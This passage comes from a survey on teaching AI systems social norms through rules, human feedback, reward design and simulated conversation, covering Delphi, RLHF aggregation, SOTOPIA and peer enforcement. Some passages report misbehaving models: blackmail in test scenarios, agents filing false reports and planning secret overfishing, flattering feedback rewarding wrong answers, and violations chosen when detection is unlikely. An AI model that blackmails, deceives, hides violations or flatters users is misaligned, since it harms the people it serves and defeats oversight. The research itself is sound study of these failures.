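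A teacher would also have to state a great many rules. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (2020), Malle, Rosen and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of settings such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and gave them a minute to list either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight settings. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one setting, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. So knowing what to do in a restaurant is little help in a boardroom, though knowing what to avoid helps somewhat more. Malle and colleagues suggest giving a robot a starting set of norms and letting people correct it, because writing out every norm may be too cumbersome.

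### Collections of everyday judgements

Another way to deal with the sheer number of norms is to pay many people to write them down and train a neural network on the result, in the hope that it will generalise to cases nobody described. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), researchers showed online workers 104,000 short descriptions of situations and asked for one to five rules of thumb about each, written as if to explain basic acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain a judgement and an action, make sense on its own, and be general enough to reuse. "It is rude to be selfish" was acceptable, but a rule about sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother was too specific. The workers produced 292,000 rules, averaging ten words each.

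The situations came from a Reddit forum for confessions, another where people ask whether they behaved badly, the advice column Dear Abby, and a collection of everyday stories. The first three attract people with something to regret or complain about, so reporting bias affects the choice of situations even though workers wrote the rules on request. The published data also don't include the gender, age or income of the people who judged the rules, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) had to request these details from the dataset's creators.

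Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, used these rules and several other collections to train Delphi, a system that judges short descriptions of actions. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The team started with a language model with 11 billion weights, already trained on common-sense questions, and fine-tuned it on 1.7 million examples. Most of these came from the much smaller set of rules in *Social Chemistry 101*, which the team expanded by combining actions with situations, turning statements into questions and reversing judgements. For example, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" appears with the answer "no, it is kind".

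A later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi matched the workers' judgements on 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. The team concluded that AI systems need explicit moral textbooks.

Other results in the same paper weaken that conclusion. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included a few dozen examples, far too few to teach it much about manners. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on one example in a thousand, and the rest of the data added only about six points. Much of the early gain probably came from learning what kind of answer the test required, while the underlying knowledge was already in the model. This fits what Strimling and colleagues later found with general-purpose models.

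### Delphi's errors and its critics

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and visitors soon found absurd and offensive answers. According to Carnegie Council, Delphi labeled spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children wasteful but spending $15 million okay. The Council also reports that Delphi gave racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and that a disclaimer appeared on the site within days.

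The developers measured some of these faults themselves. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the statements overall and about 6% of those about economic status. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. The first wording can be read as a claim about how the world is, so some of the answers that seemed prejudiced may have been descriptions of the world. Delphi also labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

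Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected to the whole Delphi project in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They pointed out that the data mixed several kinds of "should". Delphi said that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is bad, which is medical advice, and that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. The researchers also rejected the claim that Delphi only describes opinion, because a machine that answers "it's wrong" to any question is telling people what to do.

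Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging people's moral judgments. The average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox can come close to the truth because the ox has a weight to measure. They argue that morality has no such measurable answer, and that the majority is sometimes wrong, as with prejudice against Roma people in parts of Europe. Societies correct such views through argument, but nobody can argue with an average or hold it responsible.

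In 2025, Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a predictor of the judgements of mostly educated, white American crowdworkers and said it wasn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. They still defended learning from examples, arguing that it leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing the rules themselves. They also accepted that principles should sometimes overrule popular judgement, and they tried two corrections. In one, they collected new judgements on 78,131 questions from the public site, many of them about race and gender, and trained Delphi on those as well. This reduced its disagreement with the human-rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

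The objection to averaging is strongest for serious moral questions and weaker for manners. A library's norm against shouting consists mostly of nearly everyone there objecting to it. But averaging over the wrong population still gives the wrong norm, as with eating in India.

### Constitutions and model specifications

Companies that build chat assistants now write down how they want a model to behave and use the text in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude. An earlier constitution focused on explicit principles, whereas this one relies more on the model's judgement of the situation, according to *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic says it explains its reasons at length because this makes good values more likely to develop during training. *AI Value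 Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a model trained for judgement should, in principle, cope better when norms change.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which contains objectives, rules, prohibitions and ways of resolving conflicts. To teach models such rules, OpenAI developed a training method called deliberative alignment. A model first receives a request together with the relevant part of a written policy, and writes out its reasoning about the policy before answering. A second model, which also has the policy, discards the poor attempts. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on the rest with the policy text removed from the request, so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason from it. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the second model to score its answers.

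Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* gives some evidence on whether reasons help, although it concerns serious misconduct rather than manners. One measure was how often models used blackmail in invented scenarios that tempted them to. Training on very similar scenarios reduced blackmail but didn't improve their results on a separate automated assessment. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

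Examples of good conduct were often not enough, and teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others worked better. In one set of conversations, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. About 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of this material reduced misconduct on the test as much as about 85 million tokens of tempting scenarios, and gave better results on the separate assessment. In another experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave admirably, although none of this material resembled the test.

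These are a developer's results on its own models, and they don't isolate the effect of reasons. The advice conversations also differed from the scenarios because the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. A cleaner experiment would train one model on a list of rules and another on the same list with reasons, using equal amounts of text, and test both on norms that neither text mentions.

A model that has learned the reasons for its behavior also has to learn when not to mention them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) instructs its judge to treat an answer as unhelpful if it cites the assistant's rules or values to a user who hasn't asked about them. People have the same norm. For example, a guest who takes off his shoes makes the gesture slightly worse if he announces that he is doing it out of respect for the host.

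### Choosing how to state a norm

A teacher who wants quiet in a library can say "don't speak above a whisper in the reading room" or "be considerate of other readers". Anyone can check whether a learner has obeyed the first rule, but it doesn't cover loud music from headphones. The second covers the headphones and many other cases, but only if the learner already knows what bothers readers.

Vague rules are also harder to use in training. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when the rules it states about its own conduct agree with its answers. The paper notes that judges are more likely to reach similar verdicts with a precise rule than with one such as "I aim to be a good and respectful model". Training used 756 requests from eight of ten categories, and agreement between rules and answers also improved in the two categories left out. Such agreement is a limited goal,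 however, because a model can achieve it by stating a rude rule and following it.

Giving the reason along with a specific rule is a possible compromise. "Whisper, because people are trying to read" is as easy to check as the bare rule, and it also lets the learner work out that headphones should be kept quiet. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) describes teaching a child not to hit his brother with a bat. The lesson starts with the value of other people, which the child already understands, then explains that harming someone goes against it, and finally that hitting someone with a bat harms them. A child who has followed this doesn't need a separate rule about cricket bats. Reasons help less with a purely arbitrary norm, such as which colour to wear to a club dinner, where the only honest reason may be that members expect it.

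The teacher also has to choose between training a norm into the model and stating it in the input at the time of use. A club could put its dining-room rules in the model's input and change them the same afternoon, whereas changing the weights takes another round of training. But other text in the input can weaken an instruction's effect, as the car-wash trials showed. Widely shared norms that rarely change are therefore better suited to training, and local norms to the input. Research on agents that are told a local norm and must then follow it is part of the wider problem of joining an unfamiliar group.

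### Exceptions and conflicts

Someone who writes the rule "do not shout in the library" is unlikely to add "unless it is on fire". Olson and Forbus's program has nowhere to put that exception, because its context slot holds a place. Delphi could handle many exceptions that nobody had listed for it, as with the bear, but it had trouble with unlawful acts. In a passage quoted in Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's developers say that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. An emergency might excuse it, and hunger might excuse stealing to feed one's children. The difference is how much is at stake, which a list of exceptions can illustrate but can't spell out for every case.

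Two sound rules can also conflict, as when someone lies to protect a relative's feelings. Jiang and colleagues' second correction was a program that splits an action into parts and collects Delphi's judgement of each part and of several paraphrases. It adds the verdicts of ten general rules, such as "do not kill", and marks the judgements that contradict one another. An algorithm then chooses the final verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on hostile questions from the public site and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. The fixed principles helped with questions like genocide for the greater good, which Delphi alone could get badly wrong.

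OpenAI's Model Spec resolves some conflicts by ranking the company's rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. This ranking can't resolve a conflict between honesty and kindness within a single answer.

### Bad teachers and Olson's argument about luck

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Users taught it to post abuse, and Microsoft took it down the same day.

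Learning from stated norms is open to the same attack. Suppose one person tells Olson and Forbus's program that you should not hit others with a bat, and two people tell it that you may. With every sentence weighted at 0.9, Dempster's rule gives a belief of about 0.91 that hitting people is optional, which is enough for the program to accept it. However many honest teachers there are, dishonest ones need to outnumber them by only one under these settings. Lower trust in strangers would help, but somebody would then have to decide whom the program should trust.

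Olson argues that if a system takes all its beliefs about right and wrong from data, reversed data would have given it the reverse beliefs, so any correct moral belief it holds is a matter of luck. This applies to his own program as well as to Delphi. He accepts this dependence on data for conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, since only other people's expectations could justify them. For moral norms, he wants a system to check what people tell it against a few fixed principles, such as the worth of a human being. It could then record that some group approves of cruelty without treating cruelty as acceptable.

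He also proposes a test but reports no results from it. A system first learns from normal data and then from the same data with the judgements reversed. It should then change its view of conventions but not of moral wrongs.

Olson acknowledges that the fixed principles come from the programmers, so the system now depends on being lucky with its programmers. He answers that very abstract principles depend less on any one society, but accepts that this doesn't fully remove the problem. A programmer is at least easier to identify and question than an anonymous crowd, which partly answers Talat and colleagues' complaint about responsibility.

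The test also requires someone to sort norms into moral and conventional ones beforehand. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included both kinds in Delphi's training data, citing psychologists who argue that no coherent boundary separates them. Some norms are clearly moral or clearly conventional, but many everyday ones, such as not interrupting a grieving person, are partly both.

A principle that no data can override may also block legitimate exceptions. In Olson's test, the sentence "you can harm others in a coffeeshop" is a trick that a well-grounded system should reject. But a dentist might reasonably tell the same system that hurting people is all right in a dental surgery, and the system would have to know what dentists do to distinguish the two sentences.

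## Teaching by feedback on behaviour

Feedback lets people teach norms that they recognise but can't put into words. A librarian can frown at a noisy visitor without saying, or even knowing, exactly how loud is too loud. The learner has to work out what the approval or disapproval was for. Developers turn such reactions into numbers and train AI systems on them, so what a system learns depends heavily on whose reactions they collect and what they ask those people.

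### A separate channel for disapproval

Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2019), in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, described an early form of this teaching called STAR. It extends an older method, TAMER, in which a person watches a program at work and rewards or punishes its moves, and the program learns to predict these reactions. TAMER assumes that the person is judging how well a move serves the task. But an effective move can still be socially unacceptable, such as stealing a million dollars to get rich, so STAR gives the person separate buttons for judging effectiveness and social acceptability.

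The program learns one model that predicts a score for how effective the person will find a move, and another that predicts whether the person will find it permissible. It then goes through the moves from highest to lowest predicted effectiveness and picks the first one that the second model classes as permissible.

The test was a version of Tetris in which two programs take turns placing coloured blocks. Both score points for every row the team clears, but each also has its own preferences about which colours touch. A red block next to a blue one counts as −1 for the first player and +2 for the second. Under one social code, a move is acceptable unless it lowers the team's combined total, so the second player may create a red-blue pair. A stricter code forbids the second player from creating that pair because no move may harm a teammate.

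A program that had learned its policy from a person stood in for the human teacher. When the two kinds of feedback arrived on separate channels, the players improved over ten games, and in the last three they cleared nearly as many rows as permissible moves allowed. When the same feedback arrived on a single channel, they cleared many rows but in most games broke the code about as often as players that received no social feedback. A player that cleared a row in an unacceptable way could get praise and blame for the same move, with nothing to show what each was for.

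STAR assumes that every move is either clearly permissible or clearly not, and that the whole team agrees on which it is. That may hold for a small team, but a chat assistant learns from the reactions of many people who have never met and may disagree.

### From comparisons to a reward

People can't judge everything a chat assistant writes, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network to predict human judgements from a sample. Raters see a request with two possible answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train the second network, called a reward model, to score any answer. The assistant then trains by reinforcement learning, with these scores as its reward.

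The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

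Training the assistant on these scores also penalises it for drifting from the model it started as. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), training maximises the assistant's average score minus β times a measure of how far its answers have drifted. With a small β, the reward model can change the assistant a lot.

### One reward for two communities

Consider an assistant that advises dinner guests who have just been offered a second helping. In one community a polite guest accepts straight away, and in another a polite guest declines once first. Sixty raters from the first community and forty from the second compare the two pieces of advice. Each prefers the custom at home, and nobody records who comes from where. The best fit gives "accept" a lead of d over "decline once", where

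1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

This lead is the same for everybody, so the reward model scores the second community's custom as the worse answer even for guests dining there. The lead would also be 0.41 if all the raters came from one community and each chose accepting six times in ten. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that hidden groups of raters can't be detected from choices between pairs, and that detecting them requires rankings of three or more answers.

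Training can magnify even a small lead like 0.41. If the assistant gave each piece of advice half the time before training, the odds that it recommends accepting afterwards are (0.6/0.4)^(1/β) to 1. It therefore recommends accepting 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. In the second case, the smaller group's custom has almost disappeared from its advice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this kind of loss "minority erasure".

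Pooling can also work against the majority. Suppose the raters consider a third piece of advice, to refuse altogether, and compare every pair equally often. The sixty prefer accepting to declining once, and declining once to refusing. The forty prefer declining once to refusing, and refusing to accepting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that the fitted scores then follow the Borda count, an election rule that rewards an option for each rival it beats on each ballot. Accepting wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, a total of 1.2. Declining once wins 40% against accepting and 100% against refusing, a total of 1.4, so it gets the highest score even though most raters prefer accepting.

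The sixty could reverse this result by pretending to prefer refusing over declining once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that raters can have such incentives to misreport when groups differ. The outcome also depends on how developers collect the comparisons. According to a result cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the majority's choice does win if a single rater judges each comparison. Either way, both communities get the same ranking.

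The simplest remedy is to supply the missing context. A reward model scores an answer together with the request, so if the request mentions where the dinner is, the reward model can learn to favour accepting in one place and declining in the other. This works only if the raters saw the context and the user mentions it. Somebody also has to know which context matters, since the custom might depend on the host's age or religion rather than the place.

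Pluralistic methods are meant to keep the disagreement in the model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a small set of reward functions and, for each rater, a set of weights that combines those functions into a personal reward model. The data must show which rater made each comparison, but nobody has to define the groups beforehand. When one answer has to serve everyone, a voting rule combines the personal rankings. In the dinner example, two reward functions could represent both customs, but the sixty would still win a vote between them.

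*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes that a group's influence should match its share of the population. If 60% of people think a dinner guest should accept what the host offers and 40% think the guest should decline, an assistant could advise a random 60% of guests to accept and the rest to decline. It would then recommend both customs, but if the guests' hosts follow the two customs in the same proportions, 48% of guests would get the wrong advice, compared with 40% if the assistant always followed the majority. An assistant that doesn't know where the guest is dining would do better to ask.

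### The question put to raters

Raters' answers also depend on their instructions, their culture and how much time they have, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Even a small change in the question can affect their answers. If a block of flats bans large dogs, a developer could ask raters whether the dog in a photograph is large and then apply the rule, or ask them directly whether the dog breaks the rule. Logically, the two questions should give the same result.

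Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people who describe an item's features and people who judge whether it breaks a rule don't identify the same violations. They invented four codes, each prohibiting three features, for clothes at an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. For each code they collected 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people who hadn't seen the code said which features each item had, and twenty others who had seen it said whether the item broke it. In the first group, an answer counted as a violation if the person found any of the three features.

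People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the first group what the features were relevant to, such as whether a dog would suit a small indoor space, didn't remove the difference. In further checks, results didn't differ significantly by whether people judged the rule before or after the features, or by whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

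Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Wrongly finding a violation might make a dog's owner lose their home, which is more serious than wrongly describing the dog as large. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it fits the direction of the difference.

Models trained on the factual answers found more violations than the raters who had judged the rule, and they lost about as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted. All the raters were online workers judging invented rules, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a real school or forum. Still, a developer who wants an assistant to avoid objectionable remarks should ask raters whether they object to a remark rather than whether it is blunt.

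### A norm in the prompt and a norm in the reward

A developer who can express a norm as a formula can add it directly to the reward, without raters. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* and also stated the same norms in a prompt.

They used a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths cross. Each player starts with 50 points, loses some for changing speed, and gains 50 for crossing first. A collision wipes out both players' points and costs the vehicle's player 100 more and the pedestrian's 150. Ninety-six people played 3,456 games against one another. By comparing the games that went well with those that didn't, the researchers arrived at three principles:

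- **Outcome predictability:** it becomes clear early on who will cross first. A network estimates the probabilities of the three outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first, collision), and the researchers calculate their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. This is 0 when the outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely.
- **Value alignment:** one player presses ahead and the other gives way. Each player's behaviour gets an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and in good games the two angles add up to about 90°.
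- **Advantage awareness:** the player with the better starting position or speed goes first. The vehicle, which loses less in a collision, can also be somewhat bolder.

The researchers first tested five language models on moments from the recorded games. Given a plain description of the game, three of the models created a higher risk of collision than people did, but didn't get across first any more often. After the researchers added the principles to the prompt, along with running measurements of entropy and the two angles, the same three models created less risk than people and got across first about as often.

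Language models react too slowly to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had these networks play against 24 new people. When the copied model had the principles in its prompt, the network and its human opponent together scored nearly four times as much as when it had the plain prompt, and 43% more than two people playing each other. But they scored only 12% more than when the prompt simply put avoiding collisions first, so much of the gain over the plain prompt may have come from caution.

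For the reward version, the researchers trained two more networks by reinforcement learning. The first was rewarded for its own results in the game. The second received the same reward, with a penalty when the total entropy over a game rose above 5.27 or the angles strayed from a sum of 90°, and a bonus when the two players' expected combined score rose. The estimated probability of a collision settled at about 0.15 for the first network and 0.05 for the second. In a tournament of ten programs, the second network had the highest individual score and the highest combined score with its opponents. The copy of the prompted model had nearly as high an individual score. The first network did fairly well for itself but lowered its opponents' scores.

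Some of the drop in collisions may not be due to the norms, because the researchers also gave the second network twice the penalty for collision risk and a smaller reward for moving forward. The formula has no separate term for advantage awareness, although both networks' rewards already included the unequal collision penalties. The reward-trained networks played only against other programs, so it isn't known whether people would find them easier to deal with.

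The tournament compared two ways of getting a norm into a network's weights, copying a prompted model and training with a reward, and they worked about equally well. It didn't compare a live prompt with a reward. Written instructions have the advantage that anyone can read and correct them, whereas a reward requires someone to find a measurable quantity for each part of the norm.

Networks trained to copy human players did worse than the copy of the prompted model. The network trained only on the best games did worse than those also trained on mediocre ones, probably because none of its games included a recovery from a bad start. This is further evidence that observing good behaviour is not enough. However, the principles only describe what successful pairs did. The researchers didn't ask whether players would blame someone who ignored the principles, so they may be rules of good coordination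 rather than norms that a group enforces.

### Feedback from peers

Members of most human groups enforce the norms themselves. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when AI agents do the same. Language-model agents competed in three simulated settings: advertising products on social media, answering users for rival chatbot services, and fishing in a shared lake. Each setting had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Agents could report one another, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

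Half of the agents were meant to misbehave. In some runs, the researchers fine-tuned these agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. In others, they used prompts that ranged from telling the agents to win at all costs to telling them to use reports as a weapon.

The simplest mechanism removed every agent that anyone reported. In the advertising and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports against competitors, so the mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. One agent planned to report another whose post about a speaker might be taking customers away. In the fishing setting, the fine-tuned bad agents mostly reported real violations, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

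Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other mechanisms. In Checked, a small language model examines each report before anyone is removed. Backfire also removes the reporter if the check rejects the report. RepVote gives every reporter a reputation,

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that the check upheld and f the number that it rejected. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a total against the accused, and the check takes place only once this total reaches 2/3, the reputation of a new agent. An agent can protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. EscRepVote prevents this by making each false report cost more than the last, replacing f with k × (1 + 2 + ... + f). With k at 3, an agent with ten upheld and ten rejected reports has a reputation of 0.07, compared with 0.52 under RepVote.

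The table shows how well each mechanism removed violators while sparing other agents. A score of 1 is equivalent to removing agents at random, and higher is better. "Fine-tuned" agents were trained on bad advice and code, and "told to abuse" agents were explicitly told to misuse reports.

| Mechanism | Advertising, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Advertising, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishing, told to abuse |
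|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best against agents instructed to abuse reports, because they filed so many false reports that they got themselves removed. It did worse than chance against the fine-tuned chatbots, since it also removes good agents for honest mistakes. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent tested, which makes it the safer choice for someone who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

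These sanctions changed which agents remained, but the researchers didn't retrain any agent on them. An agent might also infer a norm from seeing others removed, which is a separate ability. The results show how unreliable peer reports can be as a training signal. A developer who had used the unchecked reports in the advertising setting as negative rewards would have punished many agents that had followed the norms.

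### Approval without the norm

Even honest feedback can teach the wrong lesson, because a learner may earn approval without following the norm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, for example, that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. A user who asks whether an angry letter to a neighbour is too harsh may well prefer to hear that it is fine, and an assistant that learns from such preferences will say so. The sign of this failure is that raters' scores rise while an independent measure, such as the neighbour's reaction, stays the same or gets worse.

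Replacing the raters with a model judge may not help. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026), a set of reasoning problems about rules, avoids model judges partly on the grounds that they tend to reward fluent but faulty justifications, though it doesn't measure this tendency. It instead uses a program that calculates the correct answer from formal rules, which doesn't work for a norm that nobody can state formally, such as tact.

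A learner may also discover that it loses reward only when someone notices a violation. Suppose it gains 10 points for breaking a norm and loses 30 if caught. If raters catch half of the violations, breaking the norm loses 5 points on average, but if they catch only a fifth, it gains 4. Training then favours obeying the norm only when the chance of getting caught is above a third. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few fishing agents privately propose to overfish together in secret. Those agents hadn't learned this from penalties, but their messages show that language models can plan to hide a violation. A developer can look for this failure by comparing how a system behaves when it has reason to think someone is watching with how it behaves otherwise.

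Other failures occur because the feedback doesn't identify the act that was wrong, as with STAR's single channel. A rater might reject a long, helpful answer because of one joke about the user's divorce, but the comparison records only that the whole answer lost. If jokes tend to occur in informal answers, the reward model may learn to penalise informality, making the assistant stiff with everyone. It helps to ask raters for their reasons, as Balagopalan and colleagues did when they had people mark the features that justified a finding of violation. In a long conversation, the offending remark may come many turns before the user shows annoyance, so the developer also has to divide the conversation's score among its turns.

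## Practice in simulated conversations

People learn manners partly by practising on each other, and a language model can practise in a similar way with other models playing the people. This is inexpensive, a tactless remark hurts nobody, and training can use the outcome of a whole conversation instead of a rating of each answer. By 2025, researchers had used this method to train a small model that scored higher than GPT-4o on difficult conversations in a common test of social skill. However, the test mainly measures whether speakers get what they want, and models usually play both the other speaker and the judge.

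### How SOTOPIA works

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) introduced the environment in which most of this practice takes place. Each conversation starts from a scenario that both speakers know. For example, one person is selling an antique chair for $100, and another is interested. Each speaker also has a private goal. In this example, the buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90.

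The speakers play characters with jobs, personalities, values and secrets. Friends, relatives and partners can see everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, while strangers see nothing. GPT-4 wrote the 40 characters and 90 scenarios, partly from examples in older datasets such as *Social Chemistry 101*, and the researchers checked and corrected its drafts.

The speakers take turns, and in each turn a speaker can talk, gesture, perform an action such as playing music, do nothing, or leave, all in text. The conversation ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, which is enough for people to finish most of the tasks. A judge then scores each speaker on seven dimensions.

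| Dimension | Range | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | how far the speaker achieved the private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | natural behaviour that fits the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | new and important information gained |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | whether the relationship got better or worse |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | gains and losses, now or later |
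| Secret | −10 to 0 | secrets given away |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | norms or laws broken |

The overall score is the average of the seven dimension scores, so it can't exceed about 5.7. Secrets and social rules have no positive scores because Zhou and colleagues regard keeping them as the minimum. Their example of a social rule is that speaking loudly in a library is rude. A speaker who whispers in a library gets 0, the same as one who never enters a library, so speakers can lose points on this dimension for bad manners but can't gain any for tact.

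The researchers used GPT-4 as the judge and compared its scores with those of human raters on 200 conversations. It was most reliable on goals, money and relationships. On social rules, its scores for conversations between models correlated with the human scores at only 0.33.

SOTOPIA began as a test. In the same year, Ruibo Liu and colleagues used a simulated society for training. According to *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), they were inspired by how people come to agree on values through discussion. They had language models hold such discussions, then trained a model on data extracted from them through imitation, self-criticism and "realignment". *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) then used SOTOPIA itself for training, with GPT-4's scores as the training signal.

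### Giving credit to single remarks

The judge scores a conversation only after it ends. If a developer gives every remark that score, an insult counts as a success if the conversation ends well, and a good suggestion counts as a failure if it ends badly. The problem is worse in conversation than in mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SOTOPIA-RL* that a misleading claim can help someone win a negotiation. When they trained a model with the same score for every remark, its goal score on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios fell from 6.76 to 5.61.

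Their own method, Sotopia-RL, has five steps:

1. GPT-4o plays both speakers in 100 scenarios.
2. GPT-4o reads each finished conversation and rates how much each remark contributed to the speaker's goal. The reward for a remark is this rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the final score.
3. It does the same for relationship and knowledge. The researchers rescale the three sets of rewards and average them.
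4. A reward model learns to predict this average from the conversation up to and including the remark.
5. The learner, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, first imitates GPT-4o's conversations. It then writes 16 alternative replies at each point, and training makes those that the reward model prefers more likely.

GPT-4o needs the finished conversation as input in the second step because the value of a remark often depends on what follows. When it rated remarks from the preceding conversation alone, the learner's goal score was 6.69, versus 7.81 with the full method.

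*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversation that shows how the division works. Mia wants to finish a level of her video game, and Benjamin wants help with a speech. In her four turns, Mia says she really needs to win, offers to help with the speech in return, proposes to finish in five minutes and write him a detailed outline, and says "let's get started". If her final goal score is 8 and GPT-4o rates the importance of her four remarks as 1, 2, 3 and 0 out of 3, the four methods that Yu and colleagues compared give the rewards in the table. The table also shows the goal score that each method produced on the hard scenarios when Yu and colleagues rewarded goals alone.

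| Method | Needs to win | Offers help | Five minutes and an outline | "Let's get started" | Goal score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score for every remark | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.61 |
| Full score for the key remark only | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to the full score | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 0 | 6.74 |
| Full score times importance (Sotopia-RL) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8 | 0 | 7.21 |

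When a total score of 8 is divided among the remarks in a conversation, a remark gets less if the conversation contains other good ones. Ten equally useful remarks would get 0.8 each. Sotopia-RL avoids this by rating each remark separately.

Rewarding several dimensions gives credit to remarks that help indirectly. Mia's last remark doesn't advance her goal, since Benjamin has already agreed, but it ends the negotiation on a friendly note. If it gets 0 for the goal, 0.6 for the relationship and 0 for knowledge after rescaling, its reward is the average, 0.2. Rewarding all three dimensions produced a goal score of 7.81, compared with 7.21 when only the goal was rewarded. Rewarding only the relationship produced 7.24, about the same as rewarding only the goal.

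The choice of dimensions and weights affected the goal score a good deal. Adding believability to the best combination lowered the score from 7.81 to 6.30, and doubling the weight of the goal lowered it to 7.05. The researchers compared these combinations on the same scenarios they used for their main results, so the 7.81 may be partly luck.

In all these comparisons, the other speaker was a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o. With GPT-4o itself as the partner, Sotopia-RL scored 7.17 on the hard set and 8.31 on the full set of 90 scenarios, while GPT-4o in the learner's place scored 6.97 and 8.19. Four rival methods applied to the same small model scored between 6.76 and 6.87 on the hard set. On the full set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42) and one of the rival methods, EPO (8.41), scored slightly higher than Sotopia-RL.

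### Dividing credit by simulation

Feng and colleagues object that Sotopia-RL relies on using GPT-4o to judge what mattered in a conversation after it ends. Their method, SAVOIR, removes remarks and simulates what would happen next.

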